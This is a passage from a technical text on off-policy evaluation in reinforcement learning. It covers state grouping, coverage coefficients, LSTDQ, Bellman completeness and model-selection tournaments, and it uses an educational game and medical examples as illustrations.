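$$q(\phi(s),a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid S')\,q(\phi(S'),a')\;\Big|\;S=s,A=a\Big]$$

The left side is the same for every state in the group, so the right side must be too, even if the states split it differently between immediate reward and later value. Any weighted average of the right sides therefore also equals $q$, including the average that the log provides:

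$$q(x,a)=\mathbb{E}_b\Big[R+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid S')\,q(\phi(S'),a')\;\Big|\;\phi(S)=x,\,A=a\Big]$$

This is the equation that FQE solves on grouped states. The old policy's mixture of states still determines the average reward and transitions, but the errors in the two cancel. They do not cancel in example A, because action 1 has a Q-value of 1 in $u$ and 0 in $v$.

The target policy may act differently in grouped states, as long as the log includes the original next state $S'$ so the evaluator can look up $\pi(a'\mid S')$.

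The true Q-function must also be the only solution of the grouped equation. In matrix form this equation is $q=\bar r+\gamma Kq$, where each row of $K$ contains the probabilities of the next group and action, and it has a unique solution if $I-\gamma K$ is invertible. For a table over groups with $\gamma<1$, this holds if every action occurs in every group at least once in the log. Multiplying by $K$ then only averages the entries of $q$, which is also why FQE is stable on such a table.

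Q-irrelevance is difficult to check in practice. An evaluator can compare the rewards and next groups of two states using single logged steps, but comparing their Q-values requires knowing the expected return from each state under a policy that has never run, which is what the evaluation is meant to estimate.

### Coverage in the compressed model

The averaged rewards and transitions define a small decision process on the groups, called the compressed model. Under Q-irrelevance, this model gives the correct value for the target policy, but its predictions of where the policy goes can be wrong. In example B, it predicted that the target policy would reach $y$ in a fifth of episodes, when the true share was half.

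This matters once the data are finite. Let $\bar d(x,a)$ be the target policy's discounted visit frequency in the compressed model. If sampling noise shifts the fitted equation for group $x$ and action $a$ by $e(x,a)$, the estimated value shifts, apart from higher-order terms, by

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{x,a}\bar d(x,a)\,e(x,a)$$

The log must therefore contain every group that the target policy visits in the compressed model, including any it would never visit in reality.

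Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measure this requirement for problems with $H$ steps and a target policy that always picks one particular action in each state. The usual measure of coverage, the concentrability coefficient, is the largest ratio of real visit frequencies:

$$C=\max_{t,s,a}\frac{d_t^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_t^{b}(s,a)}$$

Their aggregated concentrability coefficient replaces the numerator with frequencies from the compressed model:

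$$\bar C_\varepsilon=\max_t\;\max_{\mathcal I:\;\bar d_t(\mathcal I)\ge\varepsilon}\;\frac{\bar d_t(\mathcal I)}{d^b_t(\mathcal I)}$$

Here $\mathcal I$ is a set of groups, $\bar d_t(\mathcal I)$ is the probability that the compressed process is in one of these groups at step $t$, and $d_t^b(\mathcal I)$ is the logged frequency of being in one of these groups and taking the target policy's action. The threshold $\varepsilon$ excludes sets too improbable to affect the estimate noticeably.

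Jia and colleagues give an example in which the two coefficients differ enormously. At each step the process is in $u$, $v$ or $z$, and the evaluator groups $u$ with $v$. The target policy always takes action 1, which leads from $u$ to $v$, from $v$ to $z$, and from $z$ back to $z$. The old policy takes action 1 with probability only $1/H^2$ and otherwise takes action 2, which either keeps the state unchanged or leads to $z$, each with probability 1/2. Half the episodes start in $z$, a fraction $1/(2H)$ start in $v$, and the rest start in $u$.

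With $H=20$, the target policy has left the group by the third step in the actual process. In the log, the group consists mostly of $u$, whose share falls slowly from 95% at the first step to 87.5% at the nineteenth. After action 1, the compressed process therefore stays in the group with those probabilities, and it is still there at step 20 in 8.6% of episodes. Only about one logged episode in a million is in the group at that step, and one in 400 of those takes action 1, so the ratio is about 34 million.

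| Steps $H$ | Ordinary coefficient $C$ | Aggregated coefficient $\bar C_\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon=1/15$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,500 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 14,000 | 34 million |
| 40 | 120,000 | 130 trillion |

The ordinary coefficient grows roughly as $H^3$, while the aggregated one grows exponentially. Ratios in the compressed model can exceed the largest original ratio, although true grouped ratios cannot.

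Grouping can also make coverage much easier. If all states at each step share the same Q-values, the evaluator can merge them into one group per step. The aggregated coefficient then depends only on the share of logged episodes that take the target policy's action at each step. It equals 1 divided by the smallest of these shares, even if the log rarely visits the states that matter in the real process.

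### A lower bound, with or without whole trajectories

Jia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the coefficient in the worst case. For any process and grouping of this type, they construct a family of evaluation problems such that any method needs at least on the order of $\bar C_\varepsilon/\varepsilon$ logged transitions, up to logarithmic factors, to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$ on every problem in the family.

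The argument is simple when there are few states. Suppose one state gives a reward of either 1 or −1 and all others give nothing. The evaluator has to see that state in the log to learn its reward, which takes more data the rarer the state is. The constructed problems have so many original states that hardly any appears twice in the log. The evaluator knows that the correct Q-function is one of two candidates, but both assign equal values to grouped states. The evaluator therefore cannot tell $u$ from $v$, so the same argument applies to the compressed model.

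Applying the theorem to the three-state example gives problems that require a number of transitions exponential in $H$, even though they have only two actions, two candidate Q-functions and an ordinary coefficient of order $H^3$. The logged transitions come from a single policy that visits every state, whereas an earlier lower bound by Foster and colleagues relied on less natural data, such as data from states that no policy could reach.

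In the original construction, whole trajectories reveal the answer because they show what happened two steps after a visit to $u$ or $v$. Jia and colleagues therefore replace each step with $K$ copies. In all but the last copy, action 1 leaves the state unchanged, action 2 draws a new state from the logged distribution for that step, and the old policy chooses between them by coin flip. The probability that the policy never redraws the state in these copies is only $2^{-(K-1)}$, so with a large $K$, a trajectory is almost equivalent to a collection of unconnected transitions. The ordinary coefficient at most doubles, and the number of trajectories needed is still exponential in $H$.

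These are worst cases. If $u$ and $v$ recur often enough in a real log for an evaluator to tell them apart, the ordinary coefficient of 14,000 applies instead of 34 million. The lower bound applies to evaluators who have no basis for a finer grouping, which is realistic when each patient record is unique.

An upper bound confirms that the aggregated coefficient is the right quantity. Jia and colleagues adapt a method for comparing candidate Q-functions. It takes the candidates in pairs and groups states on which both functions have nearly the same values. With $|\mathcal F|$ candidates, one of them correct, it reaches an error of order $\varepsilon$ with on the order of

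$$\frac{\bar C\,H^6\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4}$$

transitions, where $\bar C$ is the largest aggregated coefficient over all pairs, for a smaller threshold. The gap between $1/\varepsilon$ in the lower bound and $1/\varepsilon^4$ here remains open. It is large in practice, since halving the error multiplies the upper bound by at least 16.

### LSTDQ and feature-dynamics coverage

Grouping states is a special case of using linear features. Let $\psi(s,a)$ be a vector of $d$ features, and suppose $Q^\pi(s,a)=\psi(s,a)^\top\theta^*$ for some unknown $\theta^*$. For a grouping, $\psi(s,a)$ has one entry for each pair of group and action. The entry for the group containing $s$ and the action $a$ is 1, and the rest are 0. The linearity assumption is then equivalent to Q-irrelevance.

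FQE approaches the solution through repeated regressions. LSTDQ, short for least-squares temporal difference learning for Q-functions, solves for it directly. With $\bar\psi(s')=\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\psi(s',a')$, it computes

$$M=\mathbb{E}_b\big[\psi(S,A)\,(\psi(S,A)-\gamma\bar\psi(S'))^\top\big],\qquad c=\mathbb{E}_b[\psi(S,A)\,R],\qquad \theta=M^{-1}c$$

from averages over the log. By the Bellman equation, the expected reward is a linear function of $\psi(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\bar\psi(S')\mid s,a]$. The log contains only one random next state for each step, so it gives this difference with noise, and an ordinary regression of rewards on the noisy differences would be biased. LSTDQ multiplies both sides by $\psi(S,A)$, which is unrelated to the noise in the next state and so averages it out. Statisticians call such a variable an instrument. *On Instrumental Variable Regression for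 Deep Offline Policy Evaluation* (2021) traces this interpretation to a 1996 paper by Bradtke and Barto on evaluating a policy from its own data. Lagoudakis and Parr extended the method to Q-functions and off-policy data in 2003.

LSTDQ can succeed where FQE diverges, as in the earlier example of a single feature that is 1 on the logged pairs and 2 on the pairs that follow, with $\gamma=0.9$. If the correct $\theta^*$ is 1, every logged reward is $1-0.9\times2=-0.8$. LSTDQ computes $M=-0.8$ and $c=-0.8$, so it returns exactly 1. But at $\gamma=0.5$, $M=1-0.5\times2=0$. Every logged reward is then zero whatever $\theta^*$ is, so no amount of data can determine it. For general features, we therefore have to assume that $M$ is invertible, whereas for a table over groups this follows from coverage.

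Earlier error bounds for LSTDQ often depended on how close $M$ is to being singular. That measure changes if the evaluator merely rescales the features, for instance from fractions to percentages, and it ignores where episodes start. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, replace it with a quantity they call feature-dynamics coverage. Let $B$ be the matrix that best predicts the next features linearly from the current ones, as measured by squared error on the log. Let $\psi_0$ be the average features at the start of an episode under the target policy, and let $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}_b[\psi(S,A)\psi(S,A)^\top]$. Applying $B$ repeatedly gives a predicted path of average features, and

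$$\bar\mu=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t B^t\psi_0,\qquad C_\psi=\bar\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bar\mu$$

The coverage $C_\psi$ is large if the predicted path points in a direction rare among the logged features. If the sum diverges, the equivalent formula $C_\psi=(1-\gamma)^2\psi_0^\top M^{-1}\Sigma M^{-\top}\psi_0$ still applies whenever $M$ is invertible.

With $n$ independent transitions and large enough $n$, the error of LSTDQ is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of the order

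$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\psi\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

plus terms that shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$. The number of features does not appear in the main term, although it can affect the faster-shrinking terms and how large $n$ must be. Amortila and colleagues also prove a version without those extra terms. It uses the coverage computed from the log itself, at the price of replacing $\log(1/\delta)$ with $d+\log(1/\delta)$.

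For a grouping, $B$ contains the averaged transitions, weighted by the target policy's action probabilities, and $\Sigma$ has the logged frequencies on its diagonal. If the target policy acts the same way throughout each group, the formula becomes

$$C_\psi=\sum_{x,a}\frac{\bar d(x,a)^2}{d^b(x,a)}=\mathbb{E}_b\Big[\Big(\frac{\bar d(X,A)}{d^b(X,A)}\Big)^2\Big],\qquad X=\phi(S)$$

This is aggregated concentrability again, with an average of squared ratios in place of the largest ratio.

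An evaluator can compute this coverage from the log, but good coverage is not evidence that the grouping is valid, and neither is the low variance of the ratios in example A.

### Bellman completeness and model-irrelevance

Most guarantees for FQE assume that the family of functions can express every regression target, the condition that Wang and colleagues called policy completeness. Its usual name is Bellman completeness, and it requires that for every $f$ in the family, the function

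$$(\mathcal T^\pi f)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid S')f(S',a')\;\Big|\;S=s,A=a\Big]$$

also belongs to it.

For a grouping, the family consists of all functions that are constant within groups for each action. Choosing $f=0$ gives $\mathcal T^\pi f=r$, so completeness requires grouped states to have equal rewards. Choosing an $f$ that is 1 on one group and 0 elsewhere adds $\gamma$ times the probability of moving to that group, so grouped states must also share this probability. Completeness therefore implies model-irrelevance. The converse holds if the target policy also acts the same way throughout each group. Jiang and Xie list bisimulation groupings among the main cases where completeness holds.

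Amortila and colleagues prove that, under completeness, $B$ in the compressed model predicts the average next features exactly, so $\bar\mu$ equals $\phi^\pi$, the average features under the target policy's real visits. Their coverage measure becomes $(\phi^\pi)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi^\pi$, the standard measure for linear features, which requires the log to cover only this one average direction. For a grouping, it equals the average squared value of the true grouped ratio $w_\phi$. If the grouping satisfies model-irrelevance and $\pi$-irrelevance, an evaluator therefore needs data only about groups that the target policy would actually visit.

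Splitting a group of states always preserves Q-irrelevance, because the states in each new group still share the same Q-values, but it can destroy model-irrelevance. For example, if all rewards are zero, merging all states satisfies both conditions. Splitting them arbitrarily into two groups leaves all Q-values at zero, but states in the same group may now have different probabilities of moving to the other group. Jiang and Xie note that this complicates the choice of a function family.

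### Why learned ratios can succeed where true ratios fail

Q-irrelevance also explains the odd result for MIS in example B, where the true grouped ratios gave an estimate of 1.3 and the learned ones gave the correct value of 1. For any weights $w(s,a)$, substituting the Bellman equation for the reward gives

$$\mathbb{E}_b[wR]-(1-\gamma)J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_b[wQ^\pi]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_b\Big[w\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid S')Q^\pi(S',a')\Big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid S_1)Q^\pi(S_1,a)\Big]$$

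where $w$ and $Q^\pi$ without arguments refer to $(S,A)$. The right side is the amount by which $w$ violates the balance condition for the single function $f=Q^\pi$. Weights that satisfy the condition for this function give the correct value, whether or not they equal the visit-frequency ratio.

Because $Q^\pi$ is unknown in advance, the MIS method minimax weight learning, which Uehara and colleagues proposed in 2020, searches for weights that satisfy the condition for every function in a family that contains $Q^\pi$. Uehara and colleagues showed that if the weights and the functions are both linear in the same features, the method returns the same estimate as LSTDQ. Amortila and colleagues add that, with unlimited data, the average square of the learned weights equals $C_\psi$. For a grouping, the learned weights are the compressed model's ratios $\bar d/d^b$.

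In example B, the true grouped ratios violate the condition at $y$. Arrivals from $x$ have a total weight of 0.2, but the ratio of 2.5 gives visits to $y$ a total weight of 0.5. The difference of 0.3, times the Q-value of 1 at $y$, equals the error of the estimate. The original ratios satisfy the condition because the episodes that continue come from $v$, where the ratio is also 2.5.

Li and Jiang (2026), in *Q-MMR*, extend this idea beyond linear features. Their method learns a separate weight for every logged step, working forward from the start of the episode. At each step it chooses weights so that, for every function $f$ in the family, the weighted average of $f$ over the logged actions matches its average over the target policy's actions under the previous step's weights. If the family contains $Q^\pi$, the error is at most

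$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{mismatch}_h+V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2(H+1)/\delta)}{n}}\;\sum_{h=0}^{H}\lVert\hat w_h\rVert$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\lVert\hat w_h\rVert$ is the root mean square of the weights at step $h$. The evaluator can compute everything in this bound, and the size of the family doesn't appear in it. Under completeness, the weights approach the closest approximation to the true ratio that combinations of functions in the family can provide. Without completeness they may approach something quite different and can grow exponentially with the horizon, although the bound reveals this growth when it happens. It cannot reveal that the family lacks $Q^\pi$, and in that case it no longer holds.

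### When Q-values agree only approximately

Exact equality is rare, so the size of the error matters when Q-values in a group are merely close. Suppose that for each action they differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and that every action occurs in every group in the log. Let $\bar Q(x,a)$ be the average of $Q^\pi$ over the logged states in the group. Averaging the Bellman equation as before, but replacing each next Q-value with its group's average, introduces an error of at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. Let $\hat q$ be the exact solution of the grouped equation. Since later errors are discounted,

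$$\max_{x,a}|\bar Q(x,a)-\hat q(x,a)|\le\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The difference between an original Q-value and its group's average adds at most another $\varepsilon$, so with unlimited data

$$|\hat J-J(\pi)|\le\varepsilon+\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, a disagreement of 0.1 can produce an error of 10. The bound for ROPE has the same form, because two pairs within $\epsilon$ of a common center can differ in Q-value by up to $2\epsilon$.

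The reminder app can come very close to this limit. Suppose a reminder produces 0.1 extra lessons if the user got no reminder the evening before, and no extra lessons otherwise. The target policy sends a reminder every evening, starting with a user who got none the evening before. With $\gamma=0.9$, the extra value is 0.1, all of it from the first evening. If we group users regardless of whether they got a reminder the evening before, the two grouped states have Q-values of 0.1 and 0 for sending a reminder, counting only extra lessons, and equal Q-values for not sending one, so $\varepsilon=0.1$.

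If the old app sent reminders on 1% of evenings at random, 99% of logged reminders followed an evening without one. In the grouped log, the average benefit per reminder is 0.099, and there is no evidence that the benefit wears off. FQE therefore estimates $0.099/(1-0.9)=0.99$, almost ten times the true value. The error of 0.89 is close to the maximum of 1. If the old app had sent reminders on half of all evenings, the estimate would have been 0.5.

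Errors accumulate similarly in other methods. Li and Jiang note that if the family contains only an approximation of $Q^\pi$, their bound gains a term for each step, equal to a weighted average of the approximation errors. For groupings, the learned weights are never negative and average 1, so the extra error over $H$ steps is at most about $H\varepsilon$. With other features, large positive and negative weights can make the extra error much larger.

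Narrower groups reduce this bias but leave more groups to estimate. Grouping states by the values of two candidate Q-functions, as in the upper bound of Jia and colleagues, produces about $1/\varepsilon^2$ groups when the intervals have width $\varepsilon$. This is partly why that bound contains $1/\varepsilon^4$.

*A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) applies approximate grouping to problems in which the evaluator never observes the true state. The state is then the full history of observations and actions, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Each history implies a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states, and the paper groups histories with similar beliefs. For example, if a patient is either infected or not, the belief is a single probability. With two possible observations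 and two actions, there are about a million histories after ten steps, but ten groups are enough to put the belief for every history within 0.05 of its group's center.

The approach assumes that neither the policy's action probabilities nor its value changes abruptly with the belief. If the value changes by at most $L_V$ times the distance between two beliefs, histories within $\varepsilon$ of the same center differ in value by at most $2L_V\varepsilon$. Coverage then has to hold only between groups of beliefs. For the optimal policy, $L_V$ is at most the largest reward divided by $1-\gamma$. For other policies, Zhu and Lu acknowledge that $L_V$ can be exponentially large. Keeping the bias small would then require narrow groups, and there may be too many of them for grouping to help.

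## An educational game: choosing between representations with logged data

A student's state of mind is also hidden from an evaluator, who sees only the history of what the student did. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014) compared many ways of summarizing such histories, used logged data to choose one, and then tested the resulting policy on new players.

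The game, Refraction, teaches fractions. Players split laser beams to send the right amount of power to spaceships, and many online players quit early. The task was to choose the order of the first concepts, each of which takes up two to four levels. There are seven concepts and six decisions, so every player misses one. Some concepts have to precede others, which leaves 560 possible orders. The reward is 1 for each concept a player completes after the first, and the last point also requires passing a test level.

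For about six weeks, the game chose at random among the concepts available at each decision. During that time, 11,300 players reached the first decision. The log holds 4,500 features of play per decision, such as the number of moves and the time spent on each level. The original state is the player's whole recorded history.

The researchers built several representations by reducing these features to two or three numbers, or picking two by hand, and then fitting models in which the player moves between 5, 10, 15 or 20 hidden states. For one reduction, they trained a neural network to predict how long a player would continue, then compressed the network's 100 internal features into a few uncorrelated ones. They computed a policy from each model. Other candidates were policies that chose concepts directly from the features, and fixed orders of concepts.

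### Why a policy's own model is a poor judge

*Better Education Through Improved Reinforcement Learning* (Mandel, 2017) shows that computing each policy's value in the model that produced it and choosing the highest can select the wrong policy, even with unlimited data. In its counterexample, which has three decisions, one representation records only the last action. The best policy under that representation always takes action 1 and appears to be worth −2/3, but its true value is −1. The best policy in the correct model is worth −0.7. Since −2/3 is higher than −0.7, this method selects the wrong representation and the worse policy.

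As in the robot's corridor, the model's averages include episodes with earlier actions that the policy would never take. Picking the highest of many such values worsens the problem, as it did with the AI Clinician's 500 models.

Predictive accuracy on new data is also an unreliable criterion. When Mandel and colleagues increased the number of hidden states from 5 to 20, the models assigned increasingly high probability to held-out play, but the estimated reward of their policies peaked at 10 states and then fell. A model can become more accurate by predicting details of play that don't affect which concept should come next.

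Importance sampling avoids both problems because it uses a representation only to turn a history into action probabilities. The logged rewards and the known probabilities of the random choices are the same for every candidate. A bad representation can lead to a bad policy, but it does not distort the estimate of that policy's value. Jiang and Xie compare the method to holdout validation in classification, where anyone can measure a classifier's error rate without knowing how the classifier works.

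The short horizon made this feasible. If all 560 orders were equally common and nobody quit, about 20 of the 11,300 players would have received each order in full. The researchers used SIS, which weights each reward only by the decisions before it, so the estimates for early rewards drew on many more players.

They also split the log into five consecutive periods, trained policies on four and evaluated them on the fifth. A random split would have masked changes in the population, for instance during school holidays. From each estimate they subtracted the random policy's value in the same period, so that policies would not look better just because they were tested on a period with unusually persistent players.

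### The live test

A policy with two compressed features and 10 hidden states had the best offline estimate. The game designers' carefully tested order scored below random choice. Mandel and colleagues then assigned 500 new players to each of four policies: random choice, the designers' order, the best fixed order and the adaptive policy.

The adaptive policy earned 32% more reward than random choice or the designers' order, a difference of 0.38 concepts per player ($p=0.002$ against random choice and $p<0.0001$ against the designers' order). The best fixed order was not significantly better than random choice ($p=0.112$). All four results fell within the 95% intervals from the offline estimates.

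This is good evidence that the method found a policy worth deploying. It is weaker evidence that the estimates were precise, because the intervals were wide and only four policies were deployed. The test also did not show that the chosen representation was the best, since it included no policies from rival representations. The winning policy apparently made little use of its hidden states. It used each of two fixed orders about equally often, seemingly choosing between them according to how well the player had done in the introduction.

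Selecting the policy with the higher estimate can favor the worse policy even when the estimates are unbiased. Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, call a selection rule fair if it picks the better of two policies at least as often as the worse one. Suppose one action always earns 0.1 and another always earns 1. The old policy takes the first action 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, and the new policy always takes the second. If the log contains only the first action, the new policy's estimate is 0 and the old policy is selected. With six decisions logged under the old policy, this happens 53% of the time, so the rule is unfair.

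Differences in episode length can have the same effect. In another of their examples, half the episodes are short and half last 80 steps. One policy does well in the short episodes and has a value of about 1.4, while the other does well in the long ones and has a value of about 40. The median importance-sampling estimates were 0.98 and 0.01, respectively, because nearly all long episodes in the log had negligible weight. This could matter in a game that players may leave at any time, since a policy that drives them away produces short episodes.

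Doroudi and colleagues prove that a comparison is fair if

$$w_1V_1+w_2V_2\le\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\ln(1/\delta)}}$$

where $w_i$ is the largest possible weight for policy $i$, $V_i$ its largest possible return, $\varepsilon$ a lower bound on the difference between the two values, and $\delta$ at most 0.5. For two fixed orders in Refraction with weights of 560 and returns of up to 5, the left side is 5,600. With 11,300 players and $\delta=0.5$, the values would have to differ by at least 31, which is impossible. The bound is loose and SIS has less variance than the estimator it covers, but even this large random log falls far short of a guarantee.

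### Testing a grouping on the original log

If episodes are longer or the action probabilities are unknown, importance sampling may be useless, and the evaluator has to rely on a grouping. Some conditions for a valid grouping have consequences that can be checked in the log. To test model-irrelevance, the evaluator can compare logged steps with the same group and action and check whether any dropped feature predicts the reward or the next group.

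Such a test would easily expose the grouping in example A, but small differences are much harder to find. Suppose a group in the reminder app contains two kinds of evening, with a 30% and a 33% chance of a lesson. The evaluator needs about 3,800 evenings of each kind for each action to detect this difference four times out of five at the 5% level. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. The AI Clinician's 750 clusters and 25 dose combinations form 18,750 pairs, and about 940 of them would fail at the 5% level by chance.

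A failed test does not prove that the estimate is wrong, either, as example B showed for FQE.

A second check is whether dropped features predict the old policy's *action* within a group. If they do, grouping may have introduced confounding, as it did when the clusters hid trends in blood pressure. This is a false alarm if the feature has no influence on rewards or later states. The check can also miss a serious bias, as it would in the robot's corridor, where the old policy flipped a coin whatever the robot's posture. Refraction's log may fail the check even though its actions were random, because the number of available concepts depends on which ones the player has already seen. A representation that omits the concepts already seen merges histories with different action probabilities.

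Tests of the Markov property look for dependence on the past. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) introduces a test that uses two models. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other reconstructs the previous state and action from the current ones. If the process is Markov, the errors of the two models are uncorrelated. The test multiplies the errors for many randomly chosen functions of the states and rejects the Markov property if any average product is too far from zero. In theory, only one of the two models needs to be correct.

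The backward model gives that protection only if the old policy depends on nothing beyond the state under test. If a grouping drops a feature the old policy used, this condition fails and the test relies on the forward model alone.

Shi (2025), in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, applied two such tests to hourly records of six people with diabetes. At the 5% level, both tests rejected states made of one, two or three hours of data, and neither rejected four-hour states ($p$ = 0.240 and 0.097). Policies learned with four-hour states also had the highest estimated return, −52.57, compared with −90.82 for one-hour states.

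Shi concludes that four hours are probably enough, but data from six patients is weak evidence for this. Eight-hour states scored almost as high (−54.85), and the returns were estimated with FQE. If each FQE run used the same state as the policy it evaluated, the comparison has the problem that Mandel's counterexample illustrates. The test's failure to reject also doesn't prove that four hours are enough, especially since testing is harder with longer states. In a simulated game where no finite history is enough, the test rejected almost every time with at least 100 episodes and states of up to seven steps, but less reliably with longer states.

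### Why a small Bellman error proves little

Another way to compare candidates is to measure how far each Q-function is from satisfying the Bellman equation. Write $V_i(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)Q_i(s,a)$ for the state values that candidate $Q_i$ implies. Its Bellman error at $(s,a)$ is the difference between $Q_i(s,a)$ and the expected value of $R+\gamma V_i(S')$. The log provides only one random next state for each step, and squaring the observed difference adds the variance of that outcome:

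$$\mathbb{E}_b\big[(Q_i-R-\gamma V_i(S'))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_b\big[(\text{Bellman error})^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_b\big[\operatorname{Var}(R+\gamma V_i(S')\mid S,A)\big]$$

The variance depends on the candidate value function, so the criterion favors functions that make the future look more predictable than it is. Suppose an episode starts in $s$, moves to $g$ or $z$ with equal probability, and earns 1 in $g$ and 0 in $z$, with $\gamma=1$. The true values of $s$, $g$ and $z$ are 0.5, 1 and 0. Their squared differences add up to 0.25 per episode on average, all from the random move. A wrong function with values 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4 scores only 0.14, so it would be chosen instead. Removing the variance directly requires two independent next states from the same state and action, but the data from a student or patient contain only one.

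Grouping causes a different problem because it can hide Bellman errors. In example A, FQE's wrong estimate of 0.8 for both actions has a Bellman error of exactly zero on the grouped states. On the original states, the errors are −0.2 where the action leads to $g$ and 0.8 where it leads to $z$, with a mean square of 0.16 over the first decisions in the log. Any table that FQE fits to convergence has zero Bellman error on its own grouping, even if that grouping merges all states. A small Bellman error on a representation therefore shows that the regression has converged, but it is not evidence for the representation.

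Even a small average error on the original states may not ensure an accurate value estimate, because the average weights each state-action pair by how often it appears in the log. Suppose a pair makes up 0.1% of the log but half of the target policy's visits. A Bellman error of 1 at that pair, and zero elsewhere, adds only 0.001 to the mean squared error but shifts the estimated value by 5 when $\gamma=0.9$.

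Mandel and colleagues also objected to selecting by Bellman error because a more accurate value function does not always produce a better policy, and because some methods produce a policy without a value function.

### A tournament between Q-functions

Recent methods address a narrower question than the one in Refraction. The target policy is fixed, several analyses have produced Q-functions for it, and the evaluator wants the most accurate one. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, propose LSTD-Tournament, which uses the candidates themselves as features for LSTDQ, two at a time. If one of the two is correct, the right coefficients are 1 for that candidate and 0 for the other. Checking these coefficients for all pairs leads to a simple score:

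$$\max_k\Big|\mathbb{E}_n\big[Q_k(S,A)\,\big(Q_i(S,A)-R-\gamma V_i(S')\big)\big]\Big|$$

where $\mathbb{E}_n$ is the average over held-out transitions. The candidate $Q_i$ with the lowest score wins. The score does not square the noisy difference, so the noise averages out, as in LSTDQ.

In the example with $s$, $g$ and $z$, the true function scores 0 with unlimited data. The wrong function scores 0.1 per episode when the true function serves as $Q_k$, so the tournament selects the true function. If the wrong function were the only $Q_k$, it would also score 0.

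If the true Q-function $Q_{i^*}$ is among the $m$ candidates, the winner's estimate satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat J-J(\pi)|\le\max_{i\ne i^*}\frac{24V_{\max}^3}{\sigma_{\min}(M_{i,i^*})}\sqrt{\frac{\log(8m/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the pair's LSTDQ matrix $M$, which must be invertible. The number of transitions needed for accuracy $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^4$ for BVFT, the earlier method that groups states by the values of two candidates. But the bound becomes useless when a candidate is nearly identical to the true function, even though choosing that candidate would do no harm.

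Liu and colleagues tested the method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The candidates came from 15 simulators with different gravity or 15 with different amounts of noise, and each log had 3,200 transitions. LSTD-Tournament performed well throughout, while methods that sometimes beat it failed badly in other settings. BVFT mostly made the same choices as the squared difference, possibly because the logs were too small for it to form useful groups. Selection was hardest when the simulators differed moderately, because very different simulators are easy to tell apart and very similar ones give nearly the same estimate, so a wrong choice between them changes the result little.

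If the candidates are complete simulators, choosing the one whose simulated next states are closest to the logged ones favors simulators with too little noise. Suppose the next state is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Draws from the correct simulator have a mean squared distance of 2 from the logged states, while a simulator that always predicts 0 has a distance of 1. Liu and colleagues instead use the simulators to compute possible values for the right side of the Bellman equation. If one simulator is correct, one of these values is too, and regression on the log can identify it. LSTD-Tournament uses less information than this method but, to their surprise, was generally more reliable.

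### When no candidate is exactly right

Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, drop the assumption that the true Q-function is among the candidates. Their method, pairwise Bellman validation (PBV), multiplies the noisy difference by $h_{ij}=Q_i-Q_j$. If $Q_j$ is close to the truth, $h_{ij}$ is close to the error of $Q_i$, which is the most useful function to test it against. With $\bar h_{ij}(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)h_{ij}(s,a)$, the score of $Q_i$ is

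$$\max_j\Big\{\big|\mathbb{E}_n[h_{ij}\,(Q_i-R-\gamma V_i(S'))]\big|-\tfrac14\big|\mathbb{E}_n[h_{ij}\,(h_{ij}-\gamma\bar h_{ij}(S'))]\big|\Big\}$$

and the lowest score again wins. The second term limits the influence of very inaccurate candidates. Without it, a $Q_j$ far from the truth could magnify the small Bellman error of the best candidate and give it a bad score.

The guarantee requires a coercivity condition. For every difference $h$ between a candidate and the best candidate $Q_*$, and for some $\kappa>0$,

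$$\big|\mathbb{E}_b[h\,(h-\gamma\bar h(S'))]\big|\ge\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_b[h^2]$$

This holds with $\kappa=1-\gamma$ if the data come from the target policy in its steady state, but it can fail off-policy. If $h$ doubles from each logged pair to the next and $\gamma=0.5$, the left side is zero, as in the earlier example where LSTDQ had no unique solution. Under the condition and some technical assumptions, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

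$$\lVert\hat Q-Q^\pi\rVert\le\lVert Q_*-Q^\pi\rVert+\frac2\kappa\lVert Q_*-\mathcal T^\pi Q_*\rVert+\frac{C}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{\log(12K/\delta)}{n\,g}}$$

where the norms are root mean squares over the log, $K$ is the number of candidates, $C$ is a constant, and $g\le1$ accounts for dependence between successive transitions. Near-duplicates among the candidates do not weaken this bound. However, it limits the error on logged visits, and the target policy may go elsewhere.

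A weighted version of PBV multiplies each term by an estimate of the visit-frequency ratio. It needs no coercivity condition, and its guarantee applies to the target policy's visits. However, the evaluator has to estimate the ratio well. Van der Laan and colleagues provide a similar tournament for choosing among estimated ratios.

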